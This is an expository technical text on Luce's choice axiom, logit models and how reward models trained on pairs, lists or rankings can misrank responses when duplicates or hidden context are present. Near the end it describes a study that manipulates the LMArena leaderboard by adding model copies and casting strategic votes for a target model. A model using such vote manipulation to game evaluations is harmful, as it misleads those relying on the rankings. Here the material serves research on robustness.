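To prove it, McFadden and Train approximate each person's utility by a polynomial in the attributes, with coefficients that vary from person to person. They then add very small independent Gumbel noise to each option, which turns the model into a mixed logit. Shrinking the noise has the same effect as enlarging the gaps between scores. In the pet example, a gap of 10 gives "dog" 49.997% in the set of three, so the remaining problem with duplicates can be made negligible.

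The theorem requires options to differ in their recorded attributes. An analyst who records only the number of letters in each message cannot distinguish "dog" from "cat", and no mixture based on that attribute can give them different shares. The theorem also lets the analyst use whatever functions of the attributes the approximation needs, so its guarantee does not cover a mixed logit restricted to a weighted sum of a few attributes.

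McFadden and Train state that the theorem gives no practical guidance on what kind of mixture to use or how many terms it needs. They also warn that the data may not identify the mixture, because different mixtures may fit equally well, and that estimates may grow without limit. In the pet example, if dog lovers never choose a word for a cat and cat lovers never choose "dog", every increase in the gap improves the fit, so no finite value is best. McFadden and Train consider this rare in practice, because any real model leaves out influences that act like noise.

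McFadden and Train's simulations show how hard a mixture can be to detect. In one, half of the people cared only about one attribute and half only about another, and each dataset contained 1,000 choices from sets of three. A test for mixing with a false alarm rate of about 5% detected the division in only 40% of the datasets. In another simulation, half of the people liked a single attribute and half disliked it. The test detected this difference 8% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. McFadden and Train explain that such differences are hard to distinguish from additional Gumbel noise.

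Some human choices do not fit any random utility model. If each person picks the option with the highest utility, a new option can draw people away from an existing one but cannot make it more popular. Psychologists and marketing researchers have reported exceptions, such as the asymmetric dominance effect, in which adding a slightly worse version of a product makes the original more popular. *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* relates this effect, the similarity effect and the compromise effect to conditions such as random utility and Luce's constant ratio. The duplicate problem belongs with the similarity effect, which random utility models can represent, but the McFadden-Train theorem does not cover the asymmetric dominance effect.

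### Testing the axiom on human choices

In his 1959 book, Luce suggested testing the axiom by comparing the ratio of two options' shares in a pair with their ratio in a set of three. According to Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, he calculated that a reliable test seemed to need thousands of choices.

Hausman and McFadden devised a test for data in which everybody chooses from the same set. If Luce's IIA holds, the people who chose something other than a given option should follow the same logit formula, with the same coefficients, as they would if that option had never existed. The analyst fits the model once to everyone and once without the people who chose that option, and compares the coefficients that both fits can estimate. With d for the vector of differences between them,

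T = dᵀ × (covariance of the smaller fit's estimates − covariance of the full fit's estimates)⁻¹ × d.

In large samples T follows a chi-square distribution if the logit model is correct, so an unusually high value counts against it.

They applied the test to 1,408 American households surveyed in 1975, each of which had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. The model predicted each household's choice from running costs, purchase costs, home ownership, household size and the availability of gas. When they removed the households without a dryer, the estimated effect of running costs almost tripled, while that of purchase costs stayed the same. The estimates from the full sample implied that households discounted future savings at about 120% a year, and those from the reduced sample implied about 40%. The test statistic T was 20.9; if the model were correct, T would exceed 16.8 only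 1% of the time. When they instead removed the households with electric dryers, T was 94.1.

In a nested logit with the two dryers in one nest, the estimate of k was 0.364, more than five standard errors below the value of 1 that plain logit requires. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" had equal scores, with "cat" and "feline" in one nest, this k would give "dog" a probability of about 44%, which is closer to the ideal one half than to the one third that Luce's model gives.

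These results show that the plain logit model was wrong for this dataset, but Luce's IIA may not be the reason. Hausman and McFadden stress that they tested the axiom together with the choice of explanatory variables, so either could be responsible. The survey also recorded which dryers people had, not which they had been free to buy, and nobody had experimentally removed an option. A strong rejection also doesn't identify the right nests. When the researchers put gas dryers and no dryer in one nest, which they regarded as the wrong grouping, the estimate of k was 0.405, almost 24 standard errors below 1.

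The test became one of the standard ones after its publication in 1984. In Hausman and McFadden's own calculations for a simple case with 1,000 choices, its false alarm rate was almost exactly the intended 5%. It detected a nested logit with k = 0.9 in 23% or 28% of cases, depending on which option they removed, and one with k = 0.7 in about 99%. Seshadri and Ugander report that in later simulations by Cheng and Long, the standard tests often rejected the axiom for data that obeyed it, even in very large samples, and often accepted it for data that did not. A rejection by one of these tests is therefore weak evidence against the axiom on its own.

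Evidence for mixed logit comes from a survey in which 4,654 people each chose one of six vehicles. Researchers had used an experimental design to select the six from 120 combinations of fuel, size and body type. In *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, Brownstone and Train (1999) fitted a mixed logit that let tastes for four attributes vary between people, including whether a vehicle was electric. It fitted significantly better than plain logit. The standard deviation of people's taste for non-electric vehicles was 2.46, which by itself gives the utilities of any two such vehicles a correlation of about 0.79. A new electric car would therefore take a disproportionate share of its buyers from other electric cars, whereas under plain logit it would take the same percentage of buyers from every type of vehicle.

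In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (2016), Benson, Kumar and Tomkins tested the axiom on datasets from a wider range of settings, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite the paper as showing that many datasets violate it. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins also noted that no known algorithm could work out the correct nests from choices, and developed one.

Seshadri and Ugander asked how much data any test would need if it had to catch every possible violation. They measure the size of a violation by δ, the distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy the axiom. The distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. For n options, if the violation can occur in any set, the required number of choices grows at least as fast as

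√(n × 2^n) / ((log n)^(5/2) × δ²).

If only pairs matter, the corresponding bound is n / δ². Going from 10 to 20 options multiplies the bound for all sets by about 23 and the bound for pairs by 2. Violations are hard to find because people might obey the axiom in every set but one, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of options.

These are lower limits on what the best test needs in the worst case, and they do not guarantee that any test can reach them. They are also less of an obstacle for a researcher who suspects a specific violation. To check whether "feline" duplicates "cat", the researcher can offer people the pair and the set of three and ignore all other sets. Most experiments that report violations use small comparisons like this. Seshadri and Ugander object that such results do not generalize easily to problems with many options, because the known effects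 can work in opposite directions.

Comparing choices from sets of different sizes also requires that similar people face each set. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, point out that online shops often use recommender systems to select the options each customer sees. If a shop offers "feline" mainly to cat lovers, the odds of "dog" against "cat" will be lower where "feline" is on offer, even if every customer obeys Luce's IIA. If customers treat "feline" as a duplicate of "cat", adding it raises those odds, so the two effects can cancel and hide a violation. The vehicle survey did not have this problem, because its design determined which six vehicles each person saw.

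## 2017 to 2023: reward models trained on more than two options

Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI researchers and their collaborators asked people to choose between two options, pick one of four, or rank up to nine. If people's choices satisfied Luce's IIA, all three formats would lead to the same scores, given enough data. But when people regard some of the options as interchangeable, their choices violate IIA, and the question format can change which response gets the higher score.

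### Pairs, picks and rankings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the Bradley-Terry loss to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. People watched two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards at each moment. The researchers noted that their formula was a special case of Luce's choice rule, but they modified it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error doesn't disappear when one clip is far better. The predicted probability of choosing a clip therefore never exceeds 95%.

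Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to text, but asked people to pick the best of four responses. Reading the prompt takes time, and four options make better use of that time than two. Their reward model minimised the average of

−ln( e^r(x, b) / (sum of e^r(x, c) over all four responses c) ),

where x is the prompt and b the response that the person picked. This is the multinomial logit, so the method relied on Luce's IIA for sets of four. The responses often came from a single language model, and many were similar. When the researchers did the task themselves, they agreed on the best of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

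Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to pairwise comparisons. They released more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and InstructGPT later used the same loss.

The pairs from each InstructGPT ranking overlap, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They therefore grouped all the pairs from a ranking, which meant the reward model had to process each response only once, and divided the group's total loss by the number of pairs. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that this division prevents prompts with many responses from dominating training.

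The alternative is to fit the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compared the two methods mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They assumed that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that scores are a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the right scores, and fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates in large samples. Their result helps to explain why InstructGPT's method worked, but it assumes Luce's IIA.

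Taken literally, the Plackett-Luce model also has strange implications for repeated options. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes how a researcher could use the model to reduce the number of queries. Under the model, a single ranking of four copies of response A and four of response B yields four independent comparisons of A with B. The paper adds that this reduction may be an artefact of the model, since a person is unlikely to rank each copy independently.

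### A popular response in two versions

Xu and colleagues showed that duplicate responses can do more harm than wasting queries. Their example is the pet example with unequal groups. Every list contains the same three responses. Two are interchangeable, and the 60% of people who prefer them to the third pick between them at random, so each gets 30% of the choices. The other 40% pick the third.

A reward model with a softmax over the three responses can match these shares exactly. It has to give the third response a score that is higher by

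ln(0.40 / 0.30) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

The response that most people like less now has the highest score, and tuning will push the language model towards it. If people instead compare one of the popular responses with the third, 60% prefer the popular one. Its score is then higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41, so the two responses are ranked correctly.

Both reward models fit their data perfectly, so neither more data nor a larger neural network would correct the reversal. The error comes from using a softmax, which implies Luce's IIA. Under IIA, a response that gets 30% of the choices when another gets 40% would also lose to it in a pair. Here the popular response gets 30% only because it splits the vote with its twin, which gets the other 30%.

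### When the majority loses

Real lists vary, so Xu and colleagues also analysed lists drawn at random. In their setting there are two types of response and two groups of people. Each person likes every response of one type equally and has no use for the other type. Let p be the share of people who like the more popular type. The base model, meaning the language model before tuning, produces that type with probability ζ, and each list contains K independent responses from it. The reward model gives each type one score. Their Proposition 4 states that if K is at least 3 and

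p < F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K),

then, as the number of judgements grows, the tuned model's probability of producing the popular type goes to zero.

The threshold F is the average fraction of responses that are of the popular type, among lists that contain both types. Other lists are excluded because they give no information about which type people prefer. If the two types had equal scores, the softmax would predict that people pick the popular type with frequency F. If people pick it less often, training lowers its score below that of the other type. The popular type therefore gets the higher score only if people pick it more often than F, and picking it more than half the time may not be enough.

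For a base model that produces the popular type 80% of the time, the thresholds are:

| Responses per list | Threshold F | Result with a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | the popular type scores higher |
| 3 | 0.60 | tie |
| 4 | 0.66 | the unpopular type scores higher |
| 9 | 0.77 | the unpopular type scores higher |

For pairs, the threshold is 0.5 for any base model, so a majority always wins. For longer lists, it lies between 0.5 and ζ, so the majority can lose only if the base model produces the popular type more often than people prefer it. If the base model produced it 60% of the time, the threshold for lists of four would be 0.56, and a 60% majority would still win. The failure therefore affects base models that already tend to produce popular responses, which is what developers want from the earlier stages of training.

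The complete collapse in Proposition 4 depends on a further assumption. Xu and colleagues multiply the reward by the number of judgements but keep the penalty for moving away from the base model fixed, so with enough data the penalty hardly matters. If the developer instead leaves the reward unscaled and fixes the penalty weight τ from the first section, tuning multiplies the base model's odds of producing one type rather than the other by e^(score gap/τ). With lists of four, the unpopular type's score is about 0.30 higher, so tuning still shifts responses in the wrong direction, but the shift is severe only when τ is small. The popular type falls from 80% of responses to 17% at τ = 0.1, but only to 75% at τ = 1.

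Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, has the same threshold. Xu and colleagues prove that, when an optimum exists, DPO reaches the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then tuning the language model. In simulations with an 80% base model and a 60% majority, both methods learned to produce the popular type when trained on pairs and the unpopular type when trained on longer lists.

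Lists of more than two options do occur outside research. Xu and colleagues mention software that offers a customer service agent several suggested replies, and the agent sends one or writes another. A developer could train on those picks, and the suggestions may well include several versions of the most obvious reply.

### Two methods that fail even with pairs

Some training methods have a duplicate problem even when people only compare two responses. One is inclusive learning, which Xu, Dong and two colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. It is meant to make a language model's responses reflect the variety of people's preferences. If 60% of people want one type of response and 40% want another, the model should produce them in that proportion.

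Inclusive learning has no separate reward model. It uses the logarithm of the language model's probability of writing a response as that response's score. Write P(y) for this probability. Training then adjusts the model so that, for a popular response a and an unpopular one b,

P(a) / (P(a) + P(b)) = 0.6.

Every popular response therefore becomes 1.5 times as probable as every unpopular one. Suppose there are 10 different popular responses and n unpopular ones, all equally good to the people who like them. The popular ones together have a weight of 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the unpopular ones a weight of n, so

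P(popular type) = 15 / (15 + n).

With n = 10 this gives the intended 60%, but with n = 100 it gives 13%, and with n = 1,000 it gives 1.5%. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, and the model predicts every pair correctly.

The error comes from applying the odds for pairs to everything the model could write. The language model in effect chooses from all 10 + n responses by Luce's rule, so each rewording of an unpopular idea adds to that idea's total probability. A standard reward model trained on pairs avoids this because it gives the popular type a higher score, and tuning then raises that type's share above its share in the base model, however many ways there are to word the other type.

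Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) fails for a similar reason. It penalises the language model unless the log probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin δ. When people split 60 to 40, the popular response ends up e^δ times as probable as the other. With a margin of 1, each popular response is about 2.7 times as probable as each unpopular one, so adding 100 unpopular responses would still reduce the total share of the 10 popular ones to 21%.

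Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers. If one idea takes ten words to express and another takes a thousand, there are far more ways to write the second, so the language model will tend to express it even if most people prefer the first. They did not test this prediction on real language models.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

The researchers tested the failure with longer lists. The experiment used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and 200 answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short no, while GPT-4 added some information about the physicist. The researchers set aside half of the answers for testing and built two training sets of 800 queries each from the rest. Each query in the first set offered one answer from each model, and each query in the second offered one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

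GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. It was instructed to choose as someone who wanted to learn more about the question for 70% of the queries, and as someone who wanted a concise answer for the other 30%. The simulated annotators picked an answer by GPT-4 about 70% of the time in both formats. If their choices had followed Luce's rule with a single set of scores, going from one GPT-4 answer to three would have raised that share to 87.5%. The share hardly changed, as one would expect from annotators who cared about the style of an answer and saw little difference between answers of the same style.

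The reward model was XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with an added layer that outputs a score. The researchers trained it separately on each set, averaged the results over three runs, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it correctly predicted about 70% of the choices, the same as a model that always favoured GPT-4. After training on lists of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

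The order reverses because the GPT-4 answers split their share of the choices. In the lists of four, the single answer from GPT-3.5 received 30% of the choices, and the three from GPT-4 shared 70%, or 23.3% each. A softmax fitted to these shares puts GPT-3.5 ahead by ln(30/23.3), about 0.25. In the pairs, GPT-4 leads by ln(70/30), about 0.85.

When three of the four answers come from GPT-4, the reversal occurs whenever fewer than 75% of annotators favour GPT-4, and the 70% majority here was not far below that limit. With two answers from each model, any majority would have won. The design therefore made the failure likely, but such lists may not be rare in practice. If a base model produces the popular type of response 80% of the time, about 70% of the four-response lists that include both types contain three popular responses and one unpopular one.

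One prompt is limited evidence about reward models in general. Xu and colleagues write that other prompts gave similar results, but they report no figures for them. They presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The lack of human annotators is a more serious limitation. The instructions divided the simulated annotators into two groups with clear tastes, and real people may not divide so neatly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review decades of research showing that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, and that the wording of the question, the order of the options and irrelevant alternatives can influence the result. Some annotators may have no preference at all. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the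 majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Annotators who pick at random would not remove the problem described by Xu and colleagues. They choose each type of response in proportion to how many of that type the list contains, as the softmax predicts when scores are equal, so they would shrink the gap between the scores without changing which type scores higher. Other influences, such as a habit of choosing the first option, could have different effects. An experiment in which people judge the same responses in pairs and in lists would measure the size of these effects.

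### Splitting lists into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, a heuristic that might be more robust but could have its own flaws. Statisticians call this rank-breaking, and OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT. Whether rank-breaking helps depends on what people did with the list.

Splitting can introduce errors even when people obey Luce's IIA. Suppose response a has a value of 4, b and c have a value of 1 each, rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, and annotators name only the worst of the three. They name a in 1 case out of 15 and b in 7 out of 15. Converting each answer into "both of the others beat the worst" therefore gives a seven wins over b for every loss, and more data would not bring this ratio closer to the true odds of 4 to 1.

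Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain which pairs are safe to use. If a dataset compares an item with one ranked below it, it must also compare that item with everything else ranked below it, and weight all these comparisons equally. A pick of the best response meets this condition because the winner beats every other response in the list, and a full ranking meets it too. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) cautions that results of this kind for partial rankings do not extend to random utility models in general.

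Splitting a pick of the best into pairwise comparisons is therefore safe if Luce's IIA holds. When people treat some responses as duplicates, splitting reproduces the original mistake. Suppose 100 people each pick from two interchangeable popular responses and one unpopular one. The 60 who pick a popular response each provide one comparison in which it beats the unpopular one, and the 40 who pick the unpopular response each provide two in which it beats a popular one. The unpopular response wins 80 comparisons to 60, so the Bradley-Terry model puts it ahead by ln(80/60), the same 0.29 as before. In the Oppenheimer experiment, GPT-3.5 would win 90 comparisons to 70, which also gives the same gap as the softmax. In the random lists of Proposition 4, splitting leaves the threshold F unchanged.

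A single pick doesn't show how people rank the responses they did not pick. Someone who chose one popular response would also have preferred the other popular response to the unpopular one, and a full ranking records this preference. Each of the 60 people then provides two comparisons in favour of the popular type, so it wins by 120 to 80 and leads by 0.41, just as it does when people judge pairs directly. This works for lists of any composition, because every ranking of a given list contains the same number of comparisons between the two types, and all of them favour the type the person likes.

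Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the same rankings also puts the popular type ahead in this example, but by ln 2, or 0.69:

| People provide | Fitting method | Lead of the popular type |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from a pair | Bradley-Terry | 0.41 |
| The best of three | softmax | −0.29 |
| The best of three | split into pairs | −0.29 |
| A ranking of three | split into pairs | 0.41 |
| A ranking of three | Plackett-Luce | 0.69 |

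The larger lead is a warning sign, because duplicates can help a response as well as hurt it when the data are whole rankings. People who prefer the duplicated response rank both copies above the other response, which the Plackett-Luce model counts as two wins. People who prefer the other response put it first, and their ordering of the copies gives no further information about which response is better. If the minority's response is the duplicated one, the model gives it the higher score whenever the minority is larger than 4/9 of the population (about 44%), so a response preferred by 55% of people would get the lower score.

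This reverses the practical advice one might take from Zhu and colleagues. If Luce's IIA holds, fitting whole rankings is more precise than splitting them into pairs, as InstructGPT does. But if some responses are duplicates and people fall into two camps, fitting whole rankings can converge on the wrong order, while splitting them converges on the right one. Ranking takes more effort than picking a favourite, but the extra effort is worthwhile for this problem. More complicated divisions among annotators cause different difficulties, even when all the data come from pairs.

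### When language models supply the labels

Developers can also ask a language model to compare responses, which makes long lists much cheaper to label. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) proposes a method in which a model that processes both images and text ranks examples of a simulated agent's behaviour. It fits the Plackett-Luce model to each ranking and notes that splitting the ranking into pairs would discard its joint structure. The method therefore depends on how closely the ranking model's choices follow Luce's IIA.

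Language models may not follow independence of irrelevant alternatives exactly, even though they pick each next word by a softmax over scores. Those scores depend on the prompt, so adding a third option to a question can change the scores of the first two.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this for twelve models. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, described by expected return and risk, and to answer with a single letter. Then they added a portfolio C with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Let D be the resulting change in the logarithm of the odds of A against B. Their index is

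2 / (1 + e^|D|),

which equals 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. The researchers also presented the options in different positions to correct for a preference for particular positions. The last column below translates each model's average index into the factor by which the odds would have to change in a single comparison to produce that value.

| Model | Average IIA index | Equivalent change in the odds |
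|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 times |

None of the twelve models followed the axiom closely, although they did closely follow some other rules of rational choice. For example, all of them favoured a portfolio with higher return and lower risk whenever one was available. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of two portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not. A reward model trained on the top answer alone might therefore be little affected unless two options are close, whereas one trained on the probabilities of each answer would learn the instability directly.

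The third portfolio in this test was a decoy worse than both of the others, rather than a near-copy of one of them. The test therefore doesn't show whether a language model that labels responses would split its choices among duplicates, as the simulated annotators did in the Oppenheimer experiment. The index also uses the absolute size of the change, so it doesn't show which of the two original portfolios gained.

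Buchanan and Foster link the violations to position bias, because some models that chose very unevenly between two identical portfolios also had low IIA scores. The link looks weak across all twelve models. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has one of the higher IIA scores even though it failed the test with identical portfolios almost completely.

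Further training can change a model's score in either direction. Training Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk raised its IIA index from 0.92 to 0.95, while training it to be more averse to risk lowered the index to 0.80. All the models in the study answered without reasoning first, and some dated from 2024. Newer models that reason before they choose may behave differently.

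## From 2023: a reward fitted to pairs ranks options by Borda count

Comparing responses in pairs prevented the reversal in the Oppenheimer experiment because there were only two styles of answer and the simulated annotators' preferences depended on little else. With three or more kinds of response, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs can still score response A below response B when most people prefer A to B, and whether it does so can depend on what people think of a third response.

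### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students in the United States. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content. The reward model receives only prompts and responses, not customers' incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who needed the grant.

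Formally, let u(a, z) be the utility of option a in context z, where z varies at random from one judgement to the next. Someone in context z picks whichever of a and b has the higher utility, and picks at random if they are equal. The data reveal only the overall percentage,

p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ P(u(a, z) = u(b, z)).

The context can be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions. For example, the public dataset HH-RLHF combines comparisons by people who judged helpfulness with comparisons by people who judged harmlessness. Momentary error also counts as context. If z adds independent normal noise of equal variance to every option, the result is Thurstone's Case V.

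### Why the scores follow Borda count

The Borda count of an option is its average probability of winning against the options in the pool,

B(a) = average of p(a, c) over all options c,

where the comparison of a with itself counts as 1/2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit gives a a higher score than b exactly when B(a) is higher than B(b). The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite pool, and a separate score for each option that can take any value. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, since an option that won every comparison would otherwise have no finite best score.

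The proof looks at how the loss changes when one score changes. For a comparison of a with c, the slope of the loss with respect to u(a) is the predicted probability that a wins minus the actual one. At the minimum these slopes add up to zero, so without the penalty

sum of σ(u(a) − u(c)) over c ≠ a = sum of p(a, c) over c ≠ a.

The model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for a, though it may be wrong about every individual opponent. Adding 1/2 to both sides, for the comparison of a with itself, turns the left side into the sum of σ(t − u(c)) over all options c, at t = u(a). This is the same increasing function of t for every option, so a higher score always goes with a higher win total. The penalty adds another increasing term, so the argument still holds.

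Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, find the equation for win totals in Zermelo's work. They also give a version of the theorem for pools in which some responses appear more often than others. In that version, a response's Borda count is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the pool.

### A third option reverses the order

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population with three options:

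| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |

Here p(a, b) = 0.6, p(a, c) = 0.6 and p(b, c) = 0.9. The Borda counts are

B(a) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57,
B(b) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60,
B(c) = (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33.

So b gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer a to b and a is their first choice. Solving for the scores puts b 0.15 above a, so the model predicts that only 46% prefer a to b. It overestimates a's share against c by the same 14 points, predicting 74% instead of 60%, and so gets a's total right.

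If the researchers remove c from the pool and refit the model, a leads b by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Arrow's condition keeps the set of options fixed and changes people's rankings, so a strict test needs a slightly different case. Of every 100 people, 60 rank the options a, b, c. Suppose 20 of those 60 decide that c is better than b and now rank them a, c, b. Everyone ranks a against b as before. But b now beats c only 70% of the time, its Borda count falls to 0.53, and a moves into first place. The collective ranking of a and b has changed because of opinions about c, which is what Arrow's IIA forbids.

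The fitted model still obeys Luce's IIA. Once the scores are fixed, it predicts the same odds of a against b whatever else is on offer. Arrow's condition concerns how the scores change when the data change, and here the data about c affect the scores of a and b. This happens because the Bradley-Terry model requires odds to multiply, so fitting it uses the comparisons of a with c and of b with c as evidence about a against b. If people followed the model, that evidence would agree with the direct comparisons, and including c would make no difference. In this population it disagrees. The two products in the product rule are 0.216 and 0.024, so the fitted scores cannot match all the comparisons exactly.

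### Which responses are in the pool

Removing c is only the extreme case of making it rarer. If c makes up a share q of the pool, then

B(a) − B(b) = 0.1 − 0.4q,

so b leads whenever c makes up more than a quarter of the pool. Near-copies change this share without adding any new kind of response:

| Pool | B(a) | B(b) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.55 | 0.45 | a |
| a, b, c | 0.57 | 0.60 | b |
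| two versions each of a and b, one of c | 0.56 | 0.54 | a |
| two versions of each | 0.57 | 0.60 | b |

Adding a second wording of c, the least popular of the three options, is enough to turn the third row into the fourth. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions of an answer in a pool depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people want.

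The choice of pairs can matter even more than the choice of responses. Suppose researchers compare a with c and b with c but never a with b. The model then fits both percentages exactly and multiplies the odds, which gives 6 to 1 in favour of b. It therefore predicts that 86% of people prefer b to a, although only 40% do.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking of the models. Each of the 55 models has its own score, so the setting is close to the theorem's, although some models appear in many more comparisons than others. Including or excluding one family of related models moved other models by up to four places. Some of this was chance, since removing the same number of random votes also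 moved models, but the ChatGPT, LLaMA and Command-R families had larger effects than random removal could produce.

The researchers also added copies deliberately. For each target model, they found the competitor whose copies helped it most and added ten copies of that competitor, assuming each would win and lose as the original had. Most models gained a few places, and one rose from 19th to 4th.

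### Average utility

In the three-option example, the average utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. A majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, yet the reward model puts b first. Borda count replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking of the pool, then averages the percentiles. Someone whose favourite is a therefore gives it the same percentile whether they value it at 10 or at 3.1.

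Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on simulated data with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option x below 0.8 had utility x for everyone. An option x above 0.8 had utility 2x in half of cases and 0 in the other half, so the average utility of every option was x. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.89 for option 0.79 but 0.50 for option 0.9.

The two orders agree when people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. Under a mild condition on that distribution, a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks options by average utility. Ordinary carelessness might produce such deviations. Two camps with opposite tastes violate independence, because anyone who likes one camp's response more than average likes the other camp's less.

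Other methods cannot solve the problem in general if all they have is comparisons. The proof needs only two options and two equal groups. Let a be worth 0 to everyone, and consider two possible populations:

| | Utility of b, first group | Utility of b, second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Both populations split evenly between a and b, so even unlimited comparisons give the same data for both. Any deterministic method must therefore rank a and b the same way for both populations, and is wrong about average utility in at least one of them.

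Halpern and colleagues note that the problem remains if each person chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. Suppose a third of people score b higher by 4 points and the rest score a higher by 1.05 points. Choices still split evenly, but b is ahead by 0.63 on average. Swapping a and b gives the same split with a ahead. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let η be the factor that converts them into Bradley-Terry scores, so a higher η means more consistent choices. They also report that when η is large, a language model that always gives the Borda winner can, in the worst case, fall short of the best possible average utility by a factor of about η or more. But if each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a factor much below η/2. Much of the worst-case loss therefore comes from the data, not from the Bradley-Terry model.

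### Incentives to misreport

The 20 people who changed their minds about b and c could instead have been lying. Someone who wants a to win gains nothing by exaggerating their preference for a, because a already wins every comparison they judge. But they can lower b's Borda count by choosing c over b. If a third of a's supporters do this, a gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known of this weakness of Borda count, and that it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

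Fleisig and colleagues simulated such votes on the LMArena data. Their simple strategy was to vote for the target model whenever it appeared, and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. It moved 21 of the 55 models up by more than ten places with at most 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the dataset. The attacker has to recognise the anonymous models, which the researchers could do from the text of the answers with a precision above 80% for models with public weights. They did not try the attack on the live website, whose main ranking uses more than five million votes, and they estimate that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total.

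Other voting rules share this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any deterministic rule under which at least three options can win sometimes rewards misreporting, unless it makes one voter a dictator. A paid contractor who judges random pairs also has less reason to misreport than a company that wants its model to rank higher, and less information to help them do it.

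### Is Borda count a bad rule?

No ranking rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, and Borda count violates only IIA. It respects unanimity, for example, because an option that everyone prefers to another has a higher percentile in every ranking.

A more specific criticism is that option b wins in the example even though option a is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the other options by a majority. The example has no majority cycle that could explain this result, and other voting rules would have chosen option a. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF objectives based on the Bradley-Terry model inherit these failures from Borda count.

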